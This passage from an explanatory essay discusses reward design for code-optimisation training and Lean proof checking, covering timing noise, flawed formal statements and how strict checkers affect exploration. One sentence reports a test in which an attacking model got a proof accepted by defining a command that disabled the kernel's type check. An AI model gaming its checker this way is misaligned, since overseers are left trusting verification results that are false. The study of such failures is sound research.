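A rewrite that doubles the speed has to work more than half the time, and one that runs 1.2 times as fast has to work 83 per cent of the time. *Dr. Kernel* (2026) describes the same easy option for models that write programs for graphics processors. But the inequality treats rewriting as a single choice. If training can pick out the rewrites that work, it can reinforce them even if most fail.

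If only speed above the original's were rewarded, a copy would get zero reward, and any attempt with some chance of producing a faster program would have a higher expected reward. But a broken program would also get zero, so training would not favor a working copy over a broken program.

Measuring speed well matters as much as the gate. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) first added running time to an ordinary pass-or-fail reward. The share of programs that were both correct and as fast as the top 30 per cent of human solutions rose by only 0.6 percentage points. The original tests took 0.088 seconds on average, so small timing errors could hide real differences in speed.

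With longer tests, steadier timing and redesigned rewards, that share reached 30.9 per cent for a 32-billion-parameter model, compared with 13.7 per cent under the pass-or-fail reward. Correctness stayed about the same. Some of the gains involved better algorithms. The model improved a solution's complexity class, or how running time grows with input size, in 13 per cent of cases, compared with 22 per cent for the fastest human solutions.

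Chambon and colleagues also cite an earlier method that added scores for format, correctness and speed. It made programs more efficient overall, but the share slower than every human solution rose from 0.33 to 7.33 per cent.

### Proof checkers

Formal proofs are the clearest test case for the worry that strict gates suppress exploration. In a language such as Lean, a small program called the kernel checks that every step of a proof follows from fixed rules, and a single gap makes the proof fail. Within limits on time and memory, the kernel accepts any complete and correct proof of the given statement, however unusual, because it does not compare proofs with a model solution.

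Errors in proof checking come mainly from the formal statement. Gupta and Joshi explain that the kernel certifies that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement expresses the intended problem. They cite an audit of five benchmarks that reported 4,833 findings, including trivially true statements and unprovable ones. When a statement is unprovable, the checker rejects every answer, however good the policy's mathematics. Using a model to translate informal mathematics into formal statements adds further mistakes. In one system that translated answers this way before proving them, 84.5 per cent of the accepted answers were correct.

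The software around the kernel can also be too permissive. In one of Rajan's tests, an attacking model got a Lean proof accepted by defining a custom command that switched off the kernel's type check.

If the theorem is stated correctly and the proof checker is sound, a valid proof earns the same reward whether it is familiar or unusual. False rejection then no longer reduces variety, though the other causes described earlier still do.

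Complete proofs, especially long ones, can also be too rare for a policy to learn from. If each step has a 99 per cent chance of being right, a 50-step proof succeeds 61 per cent of the time and a 300-step proof only 5 per cent. An unusual argument may well need more steps, because the results it relies on are less likely to be in the library of formal results already. A policy could therefore drift toward familiar methods even if the checker never rejected a correct proof.

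The experiments with comparably exact gates are consistent with this. The Countdown models lost valid solutions even though their checker made no mistakes. The Manufactoria tests check only a program's behaviour, not its design, so they should rarely reject a correct program. A policy trained with these tests learned to solve puzzles that its starting model had never solved. A strict gate with few false rejections does not by itself stop a policy from finding new solutions, but the policy still needs another way to reach its first successes.
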